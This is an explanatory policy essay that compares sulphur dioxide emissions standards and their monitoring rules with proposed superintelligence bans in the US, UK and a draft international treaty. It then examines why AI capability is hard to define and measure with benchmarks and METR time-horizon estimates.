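# Why emissions performance standards are a poor model for banning superintelligence

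## What does an emissions standard require, and what would a superintelligence ban forbid?

An emissions performance standard is a numerical legal limit on how much of a pollutant a factory, power plant or vehicle may release. The operator chooses how to stay under the limit, for example by burning cleaner fuel, fitting a filter or running for fewer hours. A superintelligence ban is a proposed law or treaty that would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Lawmakers introduced such bills in the United States and the United Kingdom in September 2026, and neither has become law.

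Emissions standards and superintelligence bans look alike because both prohibit a result without specifying the methods that might lead to it. This similarity, along with regulators' decades of experience writing and enforcing emissions limits, makes emissions law a natural place to look for a model. How similar the two are depends on what type of rule an emissions limit is and what exactly the bans would prohibit.

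### Four types of rule

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts regulations along two dimensions in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019). A rule can command means, by requiring a firm to take or avoid some action, or ends, by requiring it to achieve or avoid some result. A rule can also be narrow ("micro" is his term), aimed at one contributor to a problem, or broad ("macro"), aimed at the whole problem. Together, the two dimensions give four types, shown here with his workplace and building examples.

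| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Design standard: put up a hazard sign in a particular colour scheme | Performance standard: show that everyone can leave the building within a set time |
| **Broad** | Management-based rule: draw up a safety management programme and carry it out | General duty: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

Many people call design standards "prescriptive", and some use "performance-based" for rules that only require a firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them, which are management-based rules. The committee whose work Coglianese was presenting found this labelling so inconsistent that it made the rules hard to evaluate.

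Each type has its own weakness. A design standard is easy to follow and enforce, but it may suit some firms badly and leave them little room to change. Management-based rules are useful where outcomes are hard to measure, but firms and regulators may need new skills to make them work, and regulators may struggle to keep firms motivated. A general duty imposes consequences only after something has gone wrong. A performance standard leaves firms free to innovate, but it can be hard to monitor and open to gaming.

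Coglianese warns against treating such lists as conclusive. The committee found little systematic evidence for the supposed advantages of any type. Regulators used all four types together in its four case studies, which covered pipelines in the United States and Canada and offshore operations in the United States and the North Sea. The committee chose these industries because their worst accidents are rare and severe, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell from accident numbers whether its rules are reducing the risk. In that respect, what advocates of a superintelligence ban fear is more like a pipeline rupture than smokestack emissions.

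### Why the emissions limit is the model case

Coglianese gives a limit on sulphur dioxide as one example of a narrow rule about ends. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, he calls an emissions limit "a paradigmatic example of a performance standard" because it meets both parts of the definition. The firm must bring its pollution below a specific level, and the law does not mandate any particular method of pollution control, so the firm can look for the cheapest one.

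According to the same essay, all this depends on whether government agencies can specify, measure and monitor performance. Coglianese thinks people underrate how hard this can be, and he cites Volkswagen, which evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years.

Specifying the wrong result can do as much damage as measuring the right one badly. American regulators once required medicine containers to pass a test of child resistance. Manufacturers complied, but many adults could not easily open the new containers either. Frustrated adults left them open, which increased the risk of child poisoning that the rule was meant to reduce. Regulators took years to write a standard that also covered adult access. Performance standards usually improve in this way. Firms meet the test, people discover what it left out, and the agency rewrites it.

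### What the four proposals would forbid

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition: most scientists must agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the project.

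The statement is a petition without legal force, and it leaves open who would decide whether either condition is met. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. If he is right, the important feature is the burden of proof, which Coglianese lists among the ways performance standards differ from one another. An emissions limit lets a plant run as long as its releases stay under the limit, whereas the FLI statement would let nobody start until scientists broadly agree that the project will be safe.

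The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence under US federal law. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced on 3 September 2026 that the bill would impose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

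The definition of superintelligence changed between the sponsors' outline and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page outline by Sanders and Casar, counted a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The bill, introduced on 23 September, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), likewise gives the wording as "exceeds human cognitive ability" and does not mention matching it. A system that only equals people in every domain would fit the outline's definition but, on these accounts, not the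 bill's comparison with humans.

Such a system might still be illegal, because the bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That ban does not depend on how the system compares with people at most tasks, so it could in principle cover an AI with a few dangerous strengths, such as hacking and persuasion, that is poor at much else.

The bill's ban on superintelligence has no expiry date. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and it would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The bill would also outlaw systems that show certain "precursor" traits.

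The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has poor prospects. Fortune described long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) recounts that in the week of the launch, President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI in a speech at the United Nations. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes Casar in November calling for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

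Section 3 of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the British non-profit ControlAI drafted for Parliament, defines the forbidden system by whether it could defeat the institutions that would otherwise stop it. The section applies to an AI system that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It makes no comparison with human intellect, so being cleverer than people is neither necessary nor sufficient.

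Section 7 of the draft would make it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop such a system, or to engage in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Section 9 covers deployment and operation. The development offence applies to the activity itself, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a finished system. Good intentions would be no defence to the intentional offence. The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban.

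MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) carried ControlAI's announcement of the bill on 7 September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it the next day as a private member's bill, without government sponsorship. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, mainly because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government will not support this one and that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks instead.

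The most demanding definition of superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies catastrophic risk from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Their draft treaty would have a coalition led by the United States and China hold off developing superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. The treaty would work mostly by capping computing power and restricting research. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also grant that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is an exception.

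### Where the bans sit on the grid

These definitions set different thresholds, and the British one measures something else. Yet none of the four mentions an algorithm, a type of chip or a training method. A company would violate the ban whether it built superintelligence by scaling up today's language models or by using a technique nobody has thought of yet. Emissions limits work the same way. A power company breaches its sulphur limit whether the cause is high-sulphur coal or a broken scrubber, the device that removes sulphur from the exhaust gas.

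On Coglianese's grid, the core of each proposal is therefore a rule about ends, and for the most part a narrow one. The drafters fear that people will lose control of superintelligence, perhaps fatally, and the system is a step towards that harm, much as sulphur dioxide is a step towards damaged lungs. The British definition and the American disempowerment test are closer to a general duty, because they describe the system by the ultimate damage it could do. Unlike an ordinary general duty, they forbid the ability to do the damage, so they can apply before any damage occurs.

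That choice also separates all four proposals from emissions law. An emissions limit governs what a plant releases, so a plant that could pollute ten times as much still complies if its releases stay within the limit. The bans govern capability, meaning what an AI system can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not it normally does it. A superintelligent system that stayed in a laboratory and harmed nobody would still violate them. Emissions limits also typically allow some quantity above zero, while the bans allow no superintelligence at all.

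It is also unclear how much freedom the bans would leave developers. Supporters expect them to leave a good deal. Casar stressed that his bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs, and the FLI wants AI tools for health, energy and education. But Coglianese observes that if firms can reach a required end in only one way, a rule about ends gives them no more flexibility than a rule about means. A developer who cannot tell beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence can be sure of complying only by training models well below the frontier, so for that developer the performance standard would amount to an order not to train large models.

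The comparison with emissions law draws on regulatory theory and the texts of the proposals, but the sponsors use a different analogy. Sanders and Casar liken their maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Still, Casar appealed to ordinary industrial regulation when he argued against relying on voluntary commitments, telling reporters that this is "not how this works in any other industry". Emissions limits are one of the most familiar forms of that regulation.

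Ordinary emissions regulation assumes three things. First, instruments can measure emissions continuously while the plant is running. Second, harm grows with the dose, so a limit below the dangerous level protects people, and slightly exceeding the limit does little damage. Third, the authorities can correct a violation afterward, because they are still there to order repairs and fine the operator.

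## How does an emissions limit work at a power plant?

Coal contains sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when the coal burns. The gas damages lungs and helps to form acid rain, so the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, restricts it. A coal plant must keep its emission rate, the amount it releases per unit of fuel burned, below a limit, and must account for every ton it releases during the year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the detailed federal rules for both requirements and checks the results.

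### From the legal text to a number

The federal rate limit for new plants comes from section 111 of the Clean Air Act. The U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources* defines a "standard of performance" as an emissions standard that reflects "the degree of emission limitation achievable" through the "best system of emission reduction". The head of EPA must determine that this system "has been adequately demonstrated", taking into account its cost, energy needs and side effects on health and the environment.

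EPA looks for a control system that works, such as a scrubber, and calculates what emission rate a plant can achieve with it. That rate becomes the limit, and the operator can meet it with any equipment or coal. EPA can set such a limit without knowing how much sulphur dioxide is safe to breathe, because the number depends on what engineers can achieve. Drafters of a superintelligence ban cannot use this method, because nobody has a superintelligence to demonstrate a control on.

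A broader definition, in the U.S. Code's *General Provisions*, covers requirements that limit "the quantity, rate, or concentration" of emissions "on a continuous basis". Before an inspector can check such a limit, EPA has to set a number, a unit, an averaging period and a reference method, the official procedure that defines a correct measurement.

A power plant might, for example, be limited to 0.20 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat from its fuel, averaged over 30 days. A million Btu is the heat from roughly 40 to 50 kilograms of coal. Measuring emissions per unit of heat prevents an operator from meeting the limit by blowing extra air up the stack, which would dilute the sulphur dioxide in the exhaust gas without removing any. It also lets the same limit apply to large and small plants. The limit would be much stricter if the plant had to meet it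 every hour rather than on average over 30 days.

The usual reference method for sulphur dioxide is Method 6C, which uses an instrument to analyse gas from the stack. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) also lists wet-chemistry methods, which testers seldom use because they have to wait for laboratory results. Without an agreed method, an operator and an inspector could get different readings from the same stack and each claim to be right.

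### How a plant can exceed the number and still comply

Suppose the plant uses the same heat input every day. For 29 days it emits 0.18 pounds per million Btu. On the remaining day its scrubber fails and it emits 0.60, three times the limit. The 30-day average is:

(29 × 0.18 + 0.60) ÷ 30 = 5.82 ÷ 30 = 0.194

The plant complies. Even 0.78 on the bad day, almost four times the limit, would have brought the average only up to 0.20.

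This simple average is correct because the plant's heat input was the same each day. If the plant had burned twice as much coal on the bad day, that day would have counted double in an average weighted by heat. The average would have been 6.42 ÷ 31, or about 0.207, and the plant would have broken the limit.

Averaging allows for variation in coal and equipment breakdowns, but it also relies on the assumption that harm depends only on total emissions. A second plant that emitted a steady 0.194 would release the same amount of sulphur dioxide over the month as the first, so the limit treats the two alike. The assumption is roughly right for acid rain, since the acid builds up in lakes and soils over years. It is less accurate for people with asthma who live downwind, because they may react to a single hour of high emissions.

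EPA's *Primary National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Sulfur Dioxide* (2010) replaced the older 24-hour standard with a one-hour standard of 75 parts per billion to address short peaks. The limit applies to outdoor air, not to the gas in a stack, and EPA set it to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Some hours can still exceed it, because compliance depends on the 99th percentile of each year's daily peaks, averaged over three years, which excludes roughly the three worst days of each year.

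A superintelligence ban could not work this way, because a developer who ran a superintelligence for one day could not make up for it by running something weaker for the other 29.

### How regulators know what left the stack

The 0.18 and 0.60 would come from instruments in the stack. Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations, which EPA first issued in 1993, governs those instruments and generally requires coal plants to use a continuous emission monitoring system. One instrument measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the exhaust gas and another measures how fast the gas is flowing. Multiplying the two measurements by a conversion factor gives pounds of sulphur dioxide per hour, and dividing that by the heat input gives pounds per million Btu.

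The gas analyser has to sample, analyse and record at least once every 15 minutes. The operator has to report emissions for every hour the plant runs, including start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns. Each plant must have a designated representative who is responsible for the accuracy of the data.

A new monitoring system must pass certification tests, and testing continues for as long as the plant uses it. Every day, the operator feeds gas of a known concentration into the analyser. The error must not exceed 5% of the span value, roughly the highest concentration the instrument should have to measure. Every quarter, the operator repeats the check at low, middle and high concentrations, and each result must be within 5% of the true value. The gas suppliers must be able to trace their concentrations to reference materials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement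 agency.

Once or twice a year, testers measure the stack gas with the reference method while the plant's monitor runs alongside. The monitor passes this accuracy audit if the two agree to within about 10%. If they agree to within 7.5%, the next audit is due in a year instead of six months, which rewards operators for maintaining their equipment. If an audit finds that a monitor reads systematically low, the operator has to adjust later readings upwards, but the operator can't adjust them downwards if the monitor reads high.

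The plant's average of 0.194 in the worked example is only 3% below its limit of 0.20, and a monitor can pass its audit with an error three times as large. The true average may therefore have been above the limit. The plant would still legally comply, because regulators decided in advance which reading would count.

The tolerance can be even looser at very clean plants, because a monitor can also pass by coming within 15 parts per million of the reference method. If the true level is 50 parts per million, that allows an error of 30%. Regulators can accept this because a small error in the reading means only a small error in the amount of pollution.

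Operators of oil-fired and gas-fired plants may calculate their sulphur dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel they burn and the sulphur it contains, which is easier than measuring the gas in the stack.

### What happens when the monitor fails

An operator whose monitor breaks down may use an approved backup monitor or the reference method. Without either, the operator has to report a substitute value for every missing hour, and the less reliable the monitor has been, the higher that value tends to be. The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, gave these steps for sulphur dioxide as of August 2026:

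| Share of operating hours with valid data | Length of the gap | Concentration the operator must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
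| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The maximum potential concentration is an estimate of the highest level the plant could produce. Operators can base it on past readings or on fuel samples, since the sulphur in the coal limits how much sulphur dioxide the plant can emit.

EPA lets a plant with scrubbers use the milder values only for hours when its records show that the scrubber was working. For any other hour, the operator has to report the maximum potential concentration. This largely stops a plant with a good record from switching off its monitor on a bad day and reporting the average of the good hours on either side, as the top row would otherwise allow. The plant in the worked example could not have hidden its scrubber failure by switching off its monitor.

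When a plant's monitor fails, EPA's rules for substituting missing data can make its reported emissions much too high. Reported sulphur dioxide emissions from NRG Energy's Limestone plant in Texas almost quadrupled in 2025, from about 4,500 tons to some 17,000, according to *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026). The company said that its monitoring system had broken down and that the substitution rules had made it report more than it emitted. If NRG is right, the national figures for that year are somewhat too high. EPA accepts errors of this kind because otherwise plants could benefit from broken monitors.

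### What happens when a plant emits too much

The Acid Rain Program, a cap-and-trade programme that Congress created in 1990, uses the same hourly data. EPA issues a limited number of allowances, each good for one ton of sulphur dioxide, and plants can use them, sell them or save them for later. After each year ends, every plant must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emitted.

In *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Duke environmental economist Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese count tradable permits as a type of performance standard because each firm has to meet a level equal to the permits it holds. Buying these permits does not excuse a plant from its rate limit.

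According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*, a plant that is short of allowances automatically has to pay a penalty and surrender allowances from the following year to cover the shortfall. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 per excess ton in 1990 and tied it to inflation. A plant 100 tons short would owe $200,000 in 1990 dollars and start the next year with 100 fewer allowances.

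The procedure leaves little to argue about. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 77 Excess Emissions*, if the operator submits a complete plan for deducting the allowances immediately, EPA approves it "without further review". Nobody has to prove that the extra tons hurt anyone. The deduction also offsets the excess, because it leaves 100 fewer tons for someone to emit later. Like the 30-day average, but over years, this assumes that a ton avoided later makes up for an extra ton now.

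By 2023 the programme covered 3,236 generating units at 1,135 power plants (EPA, *Program Basics*, 2024). Every facility held enough allowances for 2022, according to EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023), and EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* reports 100% compliance for 2021.

Sulphur dioxide emissions from plants in the programme fell over the same period, from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 3.1 million in 2014, according to EPA's *SO₂ Trends* (2016). The total for 2022 was 852,000 tons, 93% below the 1995 level, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024).

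The perfect compliance rate is less impressive than it looks, because the cap stopped constraining plants some time ago. The law allows 8.95 million tons a year, almost three times what plants emitted in 2014. EPA's *Program Compliance* (2021) reports that about 66 million allowances were available in 2020, enough to cover that year's emissions of 778,120 tons for about 85 years.

Recent compliance is therefore weak evidence that the penalty deters anyone. Regulation also didn't cause the whole decline. EPA credits "a variety of power industry trends" with further reductions. The measurements are the more relevant achievement here because they let regulators track the decline at each plant, whatever caused it.

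### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The rules for measuring sulphur dioxide have hardly changed. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) gives January 2008 as the date of the latest revisions to Part 75. The Acid Rain Program also continues. When EPA renewed the programme's paperwork in 2025, the agency still described a capped number of allowances and a yearly auction.

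Other power-plant rules have become weaker. Reilly reports that in February 2026 EPA repealed the tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants that it had adopted under President Biden. President Trump had already exempted 71 plants from them in 2025. Big Rivers Electric Corporation (BREC), a Kentucky utility that wanted an exemption, asked for two extra years to meet a particle limit of 0.010 pounds per million Btu, arguing that one of its plants could not reliably meet it even with a new scrubber.

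EPA has also begun to withdraw its "good neighbor" plan for smog-forming pollution that crosses state lines, which the Supreme Court suspended in 2024. It has asked a court to throw out a stricter standard for soot in outdoor air. None of these rules limited sulphur dioxide itself.

Power plant emissions have become harder for the public to track. EPA used to update a spreadsheet of each plant's emissions about every three months, but it stopped without explanation. The data are still in its online database, though Reilly's outlet needed help from a former EPA employee to extract them. EPA still describes its commitment to transparency and available data as "a cornerstone" of the programmes' success on its *Progress Report* page, updated in February 2026.

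Coal plants released about 705,000 tons of sulphur dioxide in 2025, up 18% from 597,000 in 2024. Much of the increase came from a 13% rise in coal-fired generation. Amanda Levin of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that sulphur dioxide emissions rose disproportionately at the 71 exempted plants. She thought their owners were taking advantage of a more permissive climate. An EPA spokesperson replied that the toxics rules had "little or nothing to do" with sulphur dioxide.

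A plant can release more pollution without breaking its rate limit. If it burns 13% more coal at the same 0.18 pounds per million Btu, it emits 13% more sulphur dioxide and still complies. The cap on total tons is meant to prevent this growth, but it cannot while plants have tens of millions of spare allowances. Emissions limits protect people only if governments keep tightening them as conditions change.

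### When performance standards work

The sulphur dioxide limit has advantages that many other performance standards lack. In May 2002, officials from a dozen American government agencies met researchers in Washington to discuss what they had learned from their experience with such standards. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises the discussion but does not present it as a consensus. The conditions it describes are practitioners' untested judgements.

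Many participants agreed that performance standards work well when regulators can measure and verify actual performance. Some contrasted smokestacks, which an agency can monitor directly and continuously, with rare catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, which it has to predict with models. Those models cannot simulate every scenario, and their users often do not know what the models leave out. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models and data to make their plans look safer than they are.

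To choose the best possible limit, regulators also need to understand the dose-response relation, meaning how harm depends on exposure. Section 111 partly avoids this need by basing the limit on what technology can achieve. EPA could not avoid it when setting the 2010 standard for outdoor air, because it had to decide what level would protect people's health.

A faulty emissions limit at one coal plant does limited damage before somebody corrects it, but a faulty rule for aircraft or reactors can be disastrous. The workshop report suggests that a design standard, which prescribes the equipment or practice to use, might be better where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work. Superintelligence is high-risk, if the bans' drafters are right about the danger, but no existing technology is known to make it safe.

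Several participants wanted agencies to track warning signs that leave enough time to act, such as the number of times a nuclear plant shuts down in a year. A shutdown is not dangerous in itself, but frequent shutdowns suggest problems at the plant. One agency used such indicators to give each firm a regular risk rating. After two "risky" ratings in a row, the firm had to propose corrections, and the agency took progressively more control of facilities as their risk rose. To enforce a superintelligence ban this way, regulators would need signs they could measure reliably while the system was still too weak to resist.

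## Can superintelligence be defined and measured as a pollutant is?

A reading of 0.18 pounds per million Btu can settle a dispute between a power company and EPA for four reasons. Both sides agree on what it measures, since a pound of sulphur dioxide is the same in every laboratory. EPA has published a reference method, so both know which procedure counts. The instruments take readings the whole time the plant is running. The gas is the same whether or not an analyser samples it.

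The superintelligence bans would limit AI capability, which falls short on all four criteria. The gaps differ in size, and regulators could close some by decree.

### Agreeing on what to measure

An official applying the American bill would have to decide whether a system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. "Most" requires a list of tasks and a way of counting them. Chess, draughts and Go could count as three tasks or one. "Human" could mean the average adult, a trained specialist or the best person in the world, and a system may beat the average adult at tasks where it loses to the specialist. ControlAI's British draft doesn't require counting tasks, but somebody would have to judge whether a system could neutralise the armed forces or the police, and nobody could test that safely.

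In Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen made a more specific criticism of the American bill, arguing that it already covers AI that people use today. He objects to its list of precursors, not its definition of superintelligence. The bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Any one of the six makes a system illegal to build, possess or fund.

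Schlangen's main evidence is the press release that announced the bill, in which its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, wrote that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Schlangen grants that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

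A court would look at the bill's wording and at evidence about a particular system, not at a press release. But the wording is very broad. A loose reading would cover the scripts engineers have long used to try out training settings overnight, because they automate part of AI research, while a strict reading would cover only a system that could run the whole process without people. The bill does not settle which reading is right, and it never defines recursive self-improvement, a term it uses once.

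The sponsors would probably reply that they meant to cover today's most advanced systems. Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that recursive self-improvement cannot go on unabated until people have better control of the situation. A rule that exempted current models would miss the ones speeding up the research. The sponsors could add that legislatures often enact a broad phrase and let an agency set the number. Congress did this with the "best system of emission reduction", and the bill's new Department of Artificial Intelligence could presumably set the number for "greatly accelerate".

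That reply is more convincing for a licensing scheme than for a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. American courts refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves prosecutors free to decide. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision about past crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, and the Court found they had no reliable way to do so. Applying the words "could lead to" superintelligence requires a similar estimate about a technology nobody has built.

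The same judgment suggests a way to repair the bill. The Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A clause about abilities a particular system had shown in testing would therefore be legally safer than one about what a trait might lead to.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. This partly protects developers, because someone who had no idea that a trait would appear was not reckless. But the prosecution would have to show what risk the developer knew about. A developer starting a training run has much less basis for predicting the result than the operator of a coal plant with a broken scrubber, who knows roughly what the monitor will read the next day.

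### Building one score from many tests

Even if lawmakers agreed on a definition, regulators would need a reference method for measuring superintelligence. AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of skill, and companies do not all run the same ones, so it is hard to compare models across several years.

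Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale. Their approach resembles item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is:

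score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score flattens out near 0% when capability is far below the difficulty, and near 100% when it is far above.

As an example, take two imaginary benchmarks that both have a slope of 3. The easy one has a difficulty of 1 and the hard one a difficulty of 3. With the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for two OpenAI models, the formula gives these scores:

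| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 91% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 26% |

The researchers worked backwards from 1,324 real scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. They used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Because many models had been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method could compare even two models that shared no benchmark.

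The resulting order matches what users of the models would expect. GPT-4 gets 1.60, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 gets 2.51. The scale is useful for following progress, but a legal limit needs more, starting with a stable unit. If the researchers added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, each predicted score would stay the same. They had to fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. They acknowledge that a capability of about 2.6 does not mean much by itself.

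A law could set a limit on a scale with an arbitrary zero, as Celsius has, and define the unit as the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Choosing the limit would be harder. EPA could study what different concentrations of sulphur dioxide do to people with asthma before it set the outdoor air standard, but nobody knows whether superintelligence would begin at 4 or 8 on this scale, or whether the scale would still work at that level.

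A single number also hides differences that matter for a ban. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fully capture a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that involves images. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ a good deal in hacking ability, whereas a ton of sulphur dioxide from one plant is chemically the same as a ton from another.

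### Where tests stop working

The easy benchmark in the example is what researchers call saturated, meaning that it barely distinguishes between strong models. A score of 99% implies a capability of 2.53, and 99.9% implies 3.30. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o3, yet it depends on nine questions in a thousand. If a model answers every question correctly, any sufficiently high capability fits the result.

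Mistakes in the questions make a test saturate sooner. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a model cannot honestly score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences among them may be noise.

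Harder benchmarks postpone the problem, but when almost every model fails one, researchers have little evidence of how difficult it is. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, which is the part a ban on superintelligence would most depend on.

METR tried to avoid these difficulties by using time as the unit. It paid programmers to do a range of tasks, recorded how long they took, and used those times to work out how long a task each AI model could complete. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. By comparison, a smokestack monitor generally fails its audit if its readings are off by more than about 10%.

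The range was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit on the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might move the result from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

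METR could add longer tasks. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, which is little for a government, although few experienced programmers would set aside a month for it. Judging the result is harder. Work that takes weeks often has shifting goals and depends on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well. Even short programming tasks can be hard to judge. In a March 2026 comparison described in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

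The usual kind of test doesn't work above human level, because its author has to know the right answers and nobody can write an answer key for questions that no human can solve. Some abilities can be tested without one. A computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found, and winning games demonstrates a chess program's strength. But no comparable check exists for a plan to run a country or win a war, and such plans are closer to what the drafters of the bans fear.

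Still, a ban on anything better than humans requires only a comparison with people, not a full scale above human level. Evaluators can make that comparison on any test that people have also taken. This helps with the American definition, provided that somebody settles which tasks count, but it helps less with MIRI's "substantially smarter", which would require evaluators to measure how far above people a system is.

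### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the leading AI models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, though it needed a special test setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

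The two setups differ in the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it retains between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it select notes to carry forward. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

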